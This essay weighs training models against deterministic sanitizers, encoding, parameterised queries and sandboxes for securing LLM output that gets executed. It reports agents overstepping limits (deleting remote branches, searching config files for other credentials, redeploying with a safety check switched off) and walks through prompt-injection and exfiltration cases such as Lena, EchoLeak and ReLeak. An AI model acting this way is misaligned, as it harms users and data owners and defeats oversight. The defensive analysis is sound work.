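# Should safety for executable model outputs live in the model or in deterministic sanitizers?

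## How model output becomes code that runs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text does nothing by itself, but much of it goes to other programs rather than to a reader, and some of those programs act on it. A web browser builds a page from HTML, the web's markup language. A command shell starts other programs, and a database server looks up, changes or deletes records. *Active content* is text that a program will parse and run. An *execution point* is the place where this happens, whether a web page, a shell, a code interpreter or a database.

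Developers who build systems that execute model output disagree about how to make them safe. Some put ordinary code between the model and the point of execution to check the output, rewrite it or limit what it can access when it runs. Others train the model so that it seldom writes anything dangerous. A third approach restricts what the model can express. Products often combine these approaches, so it is useful to ask which of them can support a particular safety promise.

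### Where text stops being text

Suppose a model's answer contains the eight characters `<b>total`, meant to show the word "total" in bold. While they are stored in memory or sent over a network, they are only text. Their effect depends entirely on the program that parses them.

When an application inserts a model's answer into a web page unchanged, the browser reads a `<b>` tag in it as markup and displays the tagged word in bold. If the answer contained a script, the browser would run it with the page's permissions, which often include access to the visitor's logged-in session. The application can prevent this with *output encoding*, which replaces special characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as plain text. The visitor then sees a literal `<b>` on the screen instead of bold formatting.

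A Unix shell reads the same eight characters, `<b>total`, as an instruction to take input from a file named "b" and write output to a file named "total". If both files exist, the shell erases the old contents of "total". Unlike a web page, a shell has no mode that only displays the text it is given. It splits a line into a program name and its arguments, and the operating system starts that program with the permissions of whoever opened the shell.

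Databases mostly take queries in a language called SQL, and a model can supply either a value within a query or the whole query. The two arrangements look alike to the user but behave very differently. In the first, a developer writes the query and leaves a gap for the model's text, such as a customer's name. The developer can then use a parameterised query, which keeps the value apart from the command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. In the second arrangement, using parameters doesn't make the query safe, because the model wrote the command itself. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes a user who asks a chat feature on top of a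 database to delete every table. The database will delete them all unless something checks the model's query first.

### A chatbot and a coding agent

Two example systems cover most cases. The first is a support chatbot whose answers appear on a company's web page. Code in an answer could run in the browser of whoever opens the conversation, but no part of an answer should ever run.

In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews reported that a single 400-character prompt to Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, was enough to enable *cross-site scripting* (XSS), an attack in which someone else's script runs in a user's browser as if it came from the website. According to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025), the script could hand over active session cookies, the data a site uses to recognize a logged-in browser. OODA Loop's *Critical flaw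 plagues Lenovo AI chatbot* attributes the flaw to weak sanitization of input and output, and adds that attackers could potentially have reached the customer support systems. Lenovo has since secured the chatbot.

The second system is a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It consists of a model and a surrounding program that together read files, write code and run shell commands on a developer's machine. A rule against running any model output would barely affect the chatbot, but it would prevent the coding agent from doing its job. Much of the disagreement about where safety should live arises because some people are thinking of chatbots and others of coding agents.

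### OWASP's definition, and its new number

Security practitioners call the fault in Lena improper output handling. It is fifth (LLM05:2025) on the 2025 list of security risks for LLM applications published by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP is a non-profit foundation, and auditors and corporate buyers widely treat its ranked lists as a baseline. The OWASP GenAI Security Project defines improper output handling as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs" of a model before they pass to other components and systems.

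Under this definition, the fault lies with the application. If a customer asks how scripts work and the model writes one as an example, the application is still at fault if its page runs the script. OWASP reasons that anyone who can write prompts can influence the output, so an application that passes the output along unchecked gives its users indirect access to functions they should not have. OWASP distinguishes this from overreliance, the broader problem of people depending on answers that may be inaccurate or inappropriate.

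The fault is also older than language models. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a web security survey by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), places LLM05 under "output-to-execution vulnerabilities" and links it to software weaknesses catalogued long before, such as faulty output encoding. The survey treats the model as an intermediary that spreads and amplifies old web flaws, whereas earlier surveys mostly treated it as the final target.

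The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), dated 3 August 2026, has replaced the 2025 list. Improper output handling keeps its name but is now the last entry, LLM10:2026. It ranked second in 2023 and fifth in 2025, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Respan.

The fall in rank doesn't show that the problem is fading, because OWASP changed its method between editions. Earlier lists relied only on a vote of practitioners, while the 2026 list gives a quarter of the weight to a record of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The entry also became broader. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, another vendor, notes that it now covers terminals and code editors that act on control sequences in displayed text, and chat programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in an answer. Respan adds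 insecure code that coding assistants produce at scale. Invicti interprets the fall in rank as a sign that everything above the entry became more urgent, which is plausible, and a relative ranking could show little more than that.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while a separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications of December 2025, covers the model as an actor with tools, memory and downstream consequences. Anyone running a coding agent needs both. The entry on the LLM list most relevant to agents is excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) describes it as a vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output trigger damaging actions.

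### Four sources of harm

Sometimes the user wants to cause harm. A visitor coaxes a script out of a support chatbot, or a customer asks for code that attacks someone else's computer. The obvious remedy in training is *refusal*, a response that declines the request, normally in ordinary prose. With a coding agent, the user already controls the machine, so the people who need protection are mostly elsewhere.

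*Prompt injection* turns the user from culprit into victim. Someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a file, and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. He traces the weakness to the way LLMs work. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but inside a model there is only the next token to predict, with no built-in difference between an instruction and a piece of data. For that reason he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed its SQL counterpart. (OWASP uses the term more widely. As Coker reports, its definition takes in a user's own input whenever that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The Lena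 prompt would count under that definition. Under the narrower one it belongs with the users who want the harm.)

Honest mistakes can do the same damage as attacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that misjudge how far an action reaches. They mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch (a separate line of work on a codebase) for their own.

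The last source is a model that oversteps its task, pursuing a legitimate request by means the user never approved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third saw a deployment fail its safety check and tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager and finds it tricky to catch because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving. It lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, as a separate case. The two cases look much alike at the point of execution, since in both the agent does something that nobody authorized.

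Anthropic concludes that the defense is to block the action, whatever the cause. Restricting access to the production database stops a confused agent as well as a hijacked one. Training doesn't carry over in the same way, because teaching a model to ignore planted instructions does little to teach it who owns which branches. However, the causes differ in a way that matters for any defense, because only an attacker will reword a failed attempt and try again. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely about LLM security, separates accidental damage by agents from prompt injection and worries more about the second.

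### Four guarantees

"Safe output" can mean at least four things, and a protection that delivers one of them may do nothing for the others.

1. **Nothing runs where the developer expected only text.** The chatbot's answer appears on the page as words, whatever characters it contains. Lena failed here.
2. **Whatever runs cannot reach certain files, data or networks.** The coding agent may run any command it likes inside the project folder, but the developer's passwords and the production database stay out of reach. The usual means is a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs running code can reach.
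3. **What runs serves the user's purpose.** The agent deletes the branches that the user meant, and no others.
4. **The code is not itself harmful or insecure.** A login page that the agent writes does not let strangers in once the developer publishes it.

A system can easily meet one of these guarantees and fail another. An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still wipe out a week of work inside it, which satisfies the second guarantee but breaks the third. A program that does exactly what its user asked may still contain a vulnerability that an attacker finds a year later, or may itself be a weapon. In OWASP's example of the deleted tables, the query did what the user wanted but harmed the database's owner, whom only the second guarantee would have protected.

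A program can check the first two guarantees without knowing what anyone wants. It can test whether a page contains a script element, or whether a process opened a forbidden file. The third guarantee concerns only what someone wants, and the fourth depends on what the code will do in environments that may not exist yet.

### Tendencies and rules

*Trained behaviour* is what a model tends to do because of its training, including refusing requests and ignoring planted instructions. It is probabilistic, so even a model that writes a destructive command only once in ten thousand tries would write about a hundred of them in a million. That rate also assumes ordinary requests, whereas an attacker looks for the unusual ones on which the model does worst.

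A *deterministic check* is ordinary code that gives the same verdict on the same text every time. A *sanitizer* is a deterministic program that removes or rewrites the dangerous parts of a text and passes on the rest. Engineers can read and test these rules, and can reproduce any failure exactly. But a deterministic rule can be consistently wrong. For example, a filter that rejects every answer containing the word "script" will always reject a harmless answer about a film script and let through active content that doesn't contain the word.

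That filter is a *denylist*, which blocks what is on it and permits everything else. An *allowlist* permits only what is on it and blocks everything else or sends it for review. An allowlist is safer when its author forgets something, though it can still permit something it shouldn't. Either kind can also have a *parser mismatch*, where the checker parses a text differently from the program that runs it, so the checker is effectively checking a different text from the one that runs.

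Rules can also act earlier, while the model is generating output. At each step, *constrained decoding* blocks every token that would break a required format. The format often comes from a *schema*, a formal description of the fields and value types that an output must have. A schema can guarantee that a field holds a number, but not that the number is correct.

Claude Code shows that a safeguard outside the model can still depend on a model's tendencies. It originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, describes the new default on most plans, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier is separate from the agent, but it is also a language model, so it tends to block such actions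 rather than always blocking them. Claude Code therefore adds fixed rules. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user, and the agent cannot change the count by arguing. Engineers call such layering *defense in depth*, the use of several protections so that one failure does not by itself cause harm.

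## The case for enforcing safety outside the model

Many security engineers would treat a language model like a stranger typing into a web form, whose input the application checks even though most strangers are honest. The OWASP GenAI Security Project recommends, as its first control for output handling, treating the model as any other user under a *zero-trust* approach, in which engineers trust no component merely because it sits inside the system. Invicti quotes the 2026 edition of OWASP's list: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." In an OWASP announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly urges security teams to assume that AI will sometimes fail and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

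People who hold this view mostly don't object to training. An article from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, calls training-time defenses good work that nobody should abandon, but argues that teams should write hard checks for their most damaging actions before they go on hardening what reaches the model.

### The model as an untrusted user

OWASP points out that anyone who can write a model's input can influence its output. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. He argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood of attacks on an LLM and the damage they do.

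He therefore tells designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker who can reach the model's input has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that reads mail from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't have.

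Training makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them. A check in ordinary code gives the same result for a given output regardless of why the model wrote it, which O'Reilly sees as the main attraction. Detecting disguised instructions is an open-ended problem because attackers can keep inventing new disguises, whereas code can determine definitively whether a payment exceeds a fixed limit.

The same reasoning rules out a second model as the checker, since whatever fooled the first may fool the second. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) raises this objection to guardrails, filters that usually rely on another model. It also argues that a guard model small enough to be fast will miss attacks that the main model can decode and follow, while a guard model as capable as the main one makes every request slower and more expensive. By this standard, the classifier that reviews Claude Code's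 actions is a useful safeguard but doesn't count as enforcement.

Red Hat also thinks the architects of each system, rather than the model's developers, should decide how far to trust each stream of data. If developers train a model to rank some sources of text above others, they fix that ranking before anyone has built the application. I expect most model trainers to agree with at least part of this, because they can't know whether a given answer will end up in a web page or a shell.

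The case for enforcing safety outside the model depends on every output going through the check. A perfect check on the chat window doesn't help if the model can also write an unchecked file that another program opens.

### A hundred attempts

Suppose a model produces a dangerous output on 1% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of getting through one attempt safely is 0.99. The chance of getting through 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. For a failure rate *p* and *n* attempts, the formula is:

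1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Cutting the failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts to about 10%. But over 1,000 attempts the chance is back at 63%, and an automated program can easily send that many prompts. Red Hat puts the best result for models trained to rank instructions by source at around 95%, and considers one failure in 20 too many. At that rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

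The independence assumption matters a lot here. A SQL database is a deterministic engine and an LLM in general is not, as Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, points out, so an attacker can send the same prompt twice and get different results. However, real attempts share a model and often a wording, which makes their failures cluster. If 1% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, sending one randomly chosen prompt 100 times would leave the chance of success at 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure might do far better than 63%. So the figure shows how fast small rates add up, and it isn't a forecast for any product. (The need for repeated attempts also helps the defender a little. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the early failures may give it away.)

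A deterministic check doesn't have this kind of failure rate, but a text that gets past it once will get past it every time, for every attacker, until someone fixes the check. Attackers can search for such a text as they do for a prompt, so determinism alone isn't enough reason to enforce safety outside the model. The stronger argument is that no text can get past some checks, and the two best examples are output encoding and parameterised queries.

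### Output encoding

Suppose a student asks a chatbot about inequalities, and the model's correct answer includes `a<b`. If the application inserts the answer into the page unchanged, the browser treats `<b` as the start of a bold tag, and part of the answer disappears even though nobody attacked the application.

With output encoding, the application first replaces a few characters. `&` becomes `&amp;`, `<` becomes `&lt;`, `>` becomes `&gt;`, and quotation marks get codes of their own. The page now contains `a&lt;b`. A browser starts a tag only at a real `<`, so it doesn't start one here. It displays `&lt;` as `<`, and the student sees exactly what the model wrote. A program that makes the replacements one after another must replace the ampersands first. Otherwise it will encode the ampersands in its own codes, and the student will see `a&lt;b`.

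The encoder treats an inequality the same way as a malicious script, and no working `<` comes out whatever the input. It doesn't rely on a list of bad tags, so it would need no change if browsers added new tags, which would still begin with `<`. Even a model that nobody could fool would need the encoder, because truthful answers about mathematics and HTML contain characters such as `<`.

The guarantee covers only the place for which the developer chose the encoding. These harmless texts each need different treatment:

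| Where the text lands | What the model wrote | What the application should insert |
|---|---|---|
| Body of a web page | `a<b` | `a&lt;b` |
| An image's description, between double quotes | `6" pipe` | `6&quot; pipe` |
| A search term inside a web address | `salt & pepper` | `salt%20%26%20pepper` |
| A string in JavaScript, between double quotes | `6" pipe` | `6\" pipe` |

In the second row, an unencoded quotation mark would end the description after the 6. In the third, the ampersand would separate one field of the address from the next, and the site would search for salt alone. HTML encoding wouldn't help with the address, because the browser turns `&amp;` back into an ampersand before it interprets the link. It also leaves terminal control sequences unchanged. This is why the OWASP GenAI Security Project asks for context-aware encoding, and why the application has to do it, since no other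 part of the system reliably has information about where the text will go.

The project recommends a strict *content security policy* as a second barrier. This is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser about where a page may load scripts, images and other resources from.

### Parameterised queries

Databases have a similar problem with apostrophes. Suppose a support tool looks up a customer's city, and the model supplies the name O'Brien. If the application pastes the name into the query, the query ends with `WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`. The database treats the second apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to interpret `Brien'` as part of the command. Here that only produces an error message, but SQL injection works the same way.

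With a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, the developer writes this instead:

`SELECT city FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

The application sends the query to the database with the question mark still in it. The database parses the query to determine the operation, which is to compare the name column with one value and return the city. The application then sends the value separately. Because parsing is already over, the database only compares the value's seven characters, including the apostrophe, with the stored names. As with encoding, this protection doesn't depend on recognizing suspicious names.

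The record of this fix is the best historical evidence for enforcing safety outside the model. David C writes that SQL injection is nearly thirty years old and peaked around 2010, when few websites built on SQL databases had dealt with it. After a decade of breaches and better defaults, it is now rare on websites. He worries that applications built on LLMs will have a similar wave of breaches.

A question-mark placeholder in a SQL query can stand for a value, but not for a table name or command. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, therefore tells organisations not to run model-written SQL directly. It recommends parameterised queries and strict query builders, which assemble queries from permitted parts. The developer then decides what the query does, and the model only fills in the blanks.

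The Isle of Man guidance also advises organisations to require human approval before the system sends external email, changes permissions or updates a database. It further advises them never to pass model output automatically into a shell, a rule that a coding agent can't follow.

### Leaks from Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. Its answers can contain links and images, which are much more limited than programs but still caused problems.

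Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse a flaw that researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft in early 2025. One email from an outsider could cause Copilot to leak confidential material from the messages and files available to its user, who didn't have to click on anything. Several layers failed together:

- A classifier that was supposed to catch prompt injection missed the email.
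- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers had a parser mismatch with the chat window, which recognized links that the filter didn't.
- The content security policy trusted a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other servers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the kind of link involved from external content.

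The same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more flaws on 3 December 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes them as chains that turn emails into data theft, again without a click. One of the three concerned rendering. An image in Copilot's answer could carry confidential data out of the company, with Microsoft's Bing service relaying it, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The other two used documents that Copilot generated and code that it ran. Microsoft's defenses against prompt injection blocked none of them. Microsoft patched all three on its servers between September and November, and Cato knows of no affected customers. (Between the two disclosures, in June 2026, the security company Varonis found yet another way to get data out of Copilot, by chaining three bugs, as reported by Fadilpašić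 (2026), in *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool*.)

Advocates of outside enforcement see such cases as proof that a classifier isn't enough, and I think that's right. But the deterministic layers failed too. EchoLeak got past a link filter and an allowlist, both ordinary code. O'Reilly describes a similar failure in Salesforce's Agentforce, which Noma disclosed in September 2025, that exposed customer records. The allowlist there still included an expired domain, which the researchers bought for about five dollars.

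The repairs were also narrow. The last ReLeak patch came eighteen months after the EchoLeak fix, and in both cases a trusted Microsoft service relayed the data. Faisal observes that each ability Copilot gained, such as writing files or running code, became a new way for data to leave. Because the number of outputs keeps growing, it is hard to ensure that every one goes through a check.

Amazon dealt with a comparable flaw in Amazon Q for Business, its assistant for company data, by no longer rendering links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). This is the same idea as output encoding. When links appear only as text, nobody has to maintain a list of trusted destinations, but users can't click them.

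### Output that is meant to run

Amazon could do that because an assistant still works without clickable links. If everything a coding agent writes were encoded, the developer would see its commands as text, but they would never run. A product that builds interactive charts in HTML has the same problem. When some tags and commands have to work, the check must determine which ones to allow, and that depends on what the text means. Whoever writes the sanitizer or the list of approved commands has to predict correctly what each permitted item will do.

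In O'Reilly's approach, the model proposes actions in a fixed form, with a name and typed fields, and code checks the fields. In the example given, a purchasing agent may approve invoices only from registered vendors, needs human approval above $10,000, and can never approve more than $50,000. If someone tricks the agent into trying to approve a $1.2 million invoice, the code compares the amount with the limit, rejects the action before any request reaches the payment system, and notifies a person. If the invoice arrives as an ordinary email, the model may extract the amount, but the code still checks it against the company's own records.

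Enforcing safety outside the model works well for limits that somebody can write down, but it does less to ensure that an action serves the user's purpose. A fraudulent $9,000 invoice from a registered vendor could pass the fixed limits, and only a comparison with the company's records might catch it. The rules cap the loss from each mistake, but to reduce the number of mistakes, the company has to improve its records, its reviewers or the model.

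Some decisions have no useful fields to check. Whether an email is phishing is a matter of judgment, which O'Reilly leaves to the model, relying on reversible actions and human review to limit the damage. Coding agents are even harder to restrict, because in a single session one might summarize a file, write a program, run it and query company data, and any fixed set of permissions broad enough for all four would be too broad for most of them. O'Reilly would have the agent request permission for each action and lose it when the action ends. But permission to run a program does little to control what the program does, so O'Reilly also relies on sandboxes and limits on network traffic. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM, an option vendors rarely mention.

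## The case for training the model to produce safe output

Code can easily enforce a rule that can be written in advance, such as a spending limit. The case for training begins with outputs for which nobody can write such a rule, because the same text can be harmful in one context and useful in another. A model has the preceding conversation in its input when it writes a command, but a checker at the execution point usually receives only the command.

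### One command, two outcomes

In a Unix shell, `rm -r build` deletes the folder named "build" and everything in it. On many software projects this is routine, because the folder holds files that a compiler generated from the source code and will recreate the next time it runs. On another project, a colleague keeps the only copy of some hand-written installation scripts in a folder of the same name. If an agent runs the same command there, the scripts are permanently lost.

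To tell the cleanup from the disaster, a checker would need to find out:

- which folder the shell is working in, since every project can have its own "build"
- what the folder contains, and whether some tool can regenerate it
- whether another copy exists in a backup or in the project's version history
- whether another person or program is using the files
- what the user asked for

Ordinary code can look up most of the facts that determine whether a deletion is safe, but not what the user has asked for. A cautious system could also copy every folder before deleting it. Two developers might have identical machines, each with a "build" folder of test results that exist nowhere else. One has asked the agent to clear out old results. The other has asked for more disk space, an hour after mentioning that the results are for a presentation on Monday. The agent should delete the folder only for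 the first developer, and it needs the conversation to tell the two cases apart.

A checker could also receive the conversation, but only a language model is good at working out what an hour of messages implies about a folder. Such a checker would depend on trained behaviour too, as the classifier in Claude Code does.

Harm to outsiders can be equally hard to see in a program's code. A program that encrypts every file in a folder could be a backup tool or ransomware, depending on who owns the files and who keeps the key.

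Many accidents have nothing to do with purpose, though. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which two values in a program share one name. Anthropic's safety system had earlier moved the session to a lesser model, which may have contributed. But even a model that understands its task perfectly can mix up two variables. A fixed rule could forbid deleting a whole home directory, since hardly anyone wants an agent to do that.

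### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The largest developers now publicly ask for this kind of judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions so that they can act sensibly in situations their instructions don't cover.

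In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old. For a coding agent, the important part is the guidance on side effects. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. It should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and it should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed.

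OpenAI also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which only the Spec can set, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change. It makes sense for someone who is clearing out their own project and doesn't want to answer questions about every folder, but the owner of a database that the user shares may object.

Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, which is central to training and takes precedence over the company's other guidance for the model. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

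OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution, and promises to report any shortfalls in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' behaviour and safety. An auditor can use the Spec and the constitution to decide whether a given deletion was a failure, but neither company presents its document as a guarantee that such a deletion won't happen.

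### Prose, commands and HTML

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) gives a more theoretical reason to doubt external checks. It studies ChatGPT Apps, which are programs by outside companies that run inside ChatGPT and share one conversation. A malicious app can add text to that conversation that changes how the model uses another app, for example making it search for hotels in the wrong city.

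Wang and colleagues argue that even an ideal design, which gives each ChatGPT app its own conversation and inspects whatever the app returns, would leak. They compare it with a phone's operating system, where apps exchange typed messages. The system can check the type, the fields and the sender's permissions against a fixed policy and get a definite yes or no. But an app's reply to ChatGPT is prose. No schema separates a remark about the user's favourite city from an instruction phrased as such a remark, and a filter strict enough to block the instruction would also block harmless explanations. Judging the reply means interpreting it, which again requires a language model.

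A language model has to process a message's contents to judge them, and the contents can change what the model does next. An operating system, by contrast, can forward a message without acting on its contents.

Wang and colleagues count trained alignment among the defenses that only lower the odds of a successful attack. All six ChatGPT models they tested followed the planted instructions, and they call for a new architecture. Their argument still supports a narrower case for training. When the content is prose, no reliable rule exists for checking it, so the alternative to one model's judgment is usually another model's judgment.

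Commands and HTML are different because they have grammars. A parser can list every element in a web page, and ordinary code can compare that list with an allowlist. Whether the page contains a script element has a definite answer, and a parser that only builds the list doesn't follow instructions in the page. If the checker and the browser parse the page the same way, both halves of the argument fail here, and a developer can still guarantee that the page contains no scripts.

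The grammar only helps with what it describes. `rm -r build` parses the same way whether deleting the directory is routine or disastrous. Most formats also allow prose. Code can look up an email command's recipient in a list, but it can't check the body in the same way. A web page with no scripts can still contain text instructing visitors to read their passwords to a stranger over the phone. The argument of Wang and colleagues applies in full to such text.

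### Valid code with holes in it

Code can parse correctly, use only permitted operations, do what the user asked and still let an attacker in. The flaw is often an omission, such as a missing check, so a filter has no forbidden text to find.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often this happens. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each one, they removed the affected functions, the whole files or a large part of the project, which made 450 tasks. They then asked coding agents to write the missing code from specifications that described what it should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and, separately, whether attacks on it succeeded.

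Five of the six models produced working code on roughly 90% of tasks, and the sixth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so on 73.6%. Scores were far lower for code that both worked and resisted the attacks, ranging from 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest.

These figures don't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure, because every task sits where human programmers had already made a mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the benchmark, and its model, Qwen3.8-Max, drafted the specifications and helped write the tests, though it finished in the middle of the field. But *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate benchmark, SecureVibeBench, where the best pairing of agent and model produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of 105 tasks in C and C++. *Beyond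 Passing Tests* (2026) reports that on BaxBench, an earlier test in which models write web backends, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

Averaged over the six models, Wu and colleagues found working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but in only 0.7% where the danger was revealing private information. A careful programmer routinely checks the length of a buffer, but deciding which data to withhold depends on a policy that the specification left out. The agents in the study had no human to ask, though real agents often do.

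These trained models mostly failed, which could look like an argument against training. The best evidence that training could do better comes from a follow-up that added to every task one sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With a one-sentence reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
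| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the four models could evidently write much safer code than they did by default. Training could make the safer version the default, which matters because people seldom ask for it. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found few questions about the code's security.

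The application can add the reminder itself, with no new training, and probably should. But the benefit depends on how each model responds, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely responded. Even with the reminder, more than half the tasks stayed insecure or broken for every model, and leaks of private information hardly improved.

Coding agents also copy security flaws from the surrounding code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair had the same missing code and the same description of it, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. The researchers then tested the agents' code with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

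GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in secure projects and 42% of the time in insecure ones. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. When agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated ones, insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct, secure programs by an average of only 3.4 points. Warnings against copying bugs reduced the effect in the C and C++ projects but didn't remove it.

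Developers normally want an agent to follow a project's conventions, so training has to teach it to keep the project's style without copying its bugs. In the web tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit that agents got from secure neighbouring code, compared with telling them to follow the existing style. This suggests that the warning made agents rely less on existing code, whether or not it was secure.

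### What analysers, tests and reviewers miss

Developers who prefer outside enforcement can reasonably reply that they already have tools for checking code before it runs.

Static analysis examines source code without running it, usually by searching for known faulty patterns. It takes little effort to run, gives repeatable results, and works well for mistakes that look the same wherever they occur. It is much less useful when the flaw depends on an unwritten policy. If a web service returns customers' home addresses along with their names, no pattern in the code shows whether the addresses were confidential.

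Wu and colleagues found a related weakness in the security tests they inherited when building their benchmark. Many of the tests inspected the source text, and some would pass a program just because it contained certain comments. Their experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

Tests of a running program measure what it does only on the inputs that somebody thought to try. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed an error they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it had used a file parser in a default mode that trusts the contents of an upload too much. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the parser's safe mode and passed. Security tests can also miss flaws. Sun and colleagues point out that although a successful attack proves that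 a flaw exists, a failed one doesn't rule out others.

Of these checks, only human review deals directly with what the code is for. But agents write more code than people can read, and Sun and colleagues report that developers review a shrinking share of it. Reviewers may also trust it too much. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which having an AI assistant made people's code significantly less secure but made them more likely to think it was safe. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites similar evidence that developers over-trust generated code and skip critical review.

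Models can catch some of the flaws in their own code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The researchers asked only agents whose code had a flaw, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. Still, the agents could often identify a mistake they had just made, which suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the whole problem. Further training might close the gap between recognizing mistakes and avoiding them.

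Teams that rely on analysers and reviewers also gain from a better-trained model, because fewer flaws get past them. If review catches 70 of every 100 flaws, 30 reach users. If training halves the number of flaws and the rest are no harder to spot, 15 reach users.

### Models that leave their filters behind

Every external check described so far is part of an application. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model in their own application on their own computer, and the developer can't make them add a sanitizer, a sandbox or a reviewer.

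Trained behaviour is the only protection included when someone downloads a model's weights. A hobbyist who connects the model straight to a shell, with no checks, still benefits if it tends to ask before deleting things. This gives developers who are considering publishing weights a strong reason to invest in training, since later filter updates won't reach downloaded copies.

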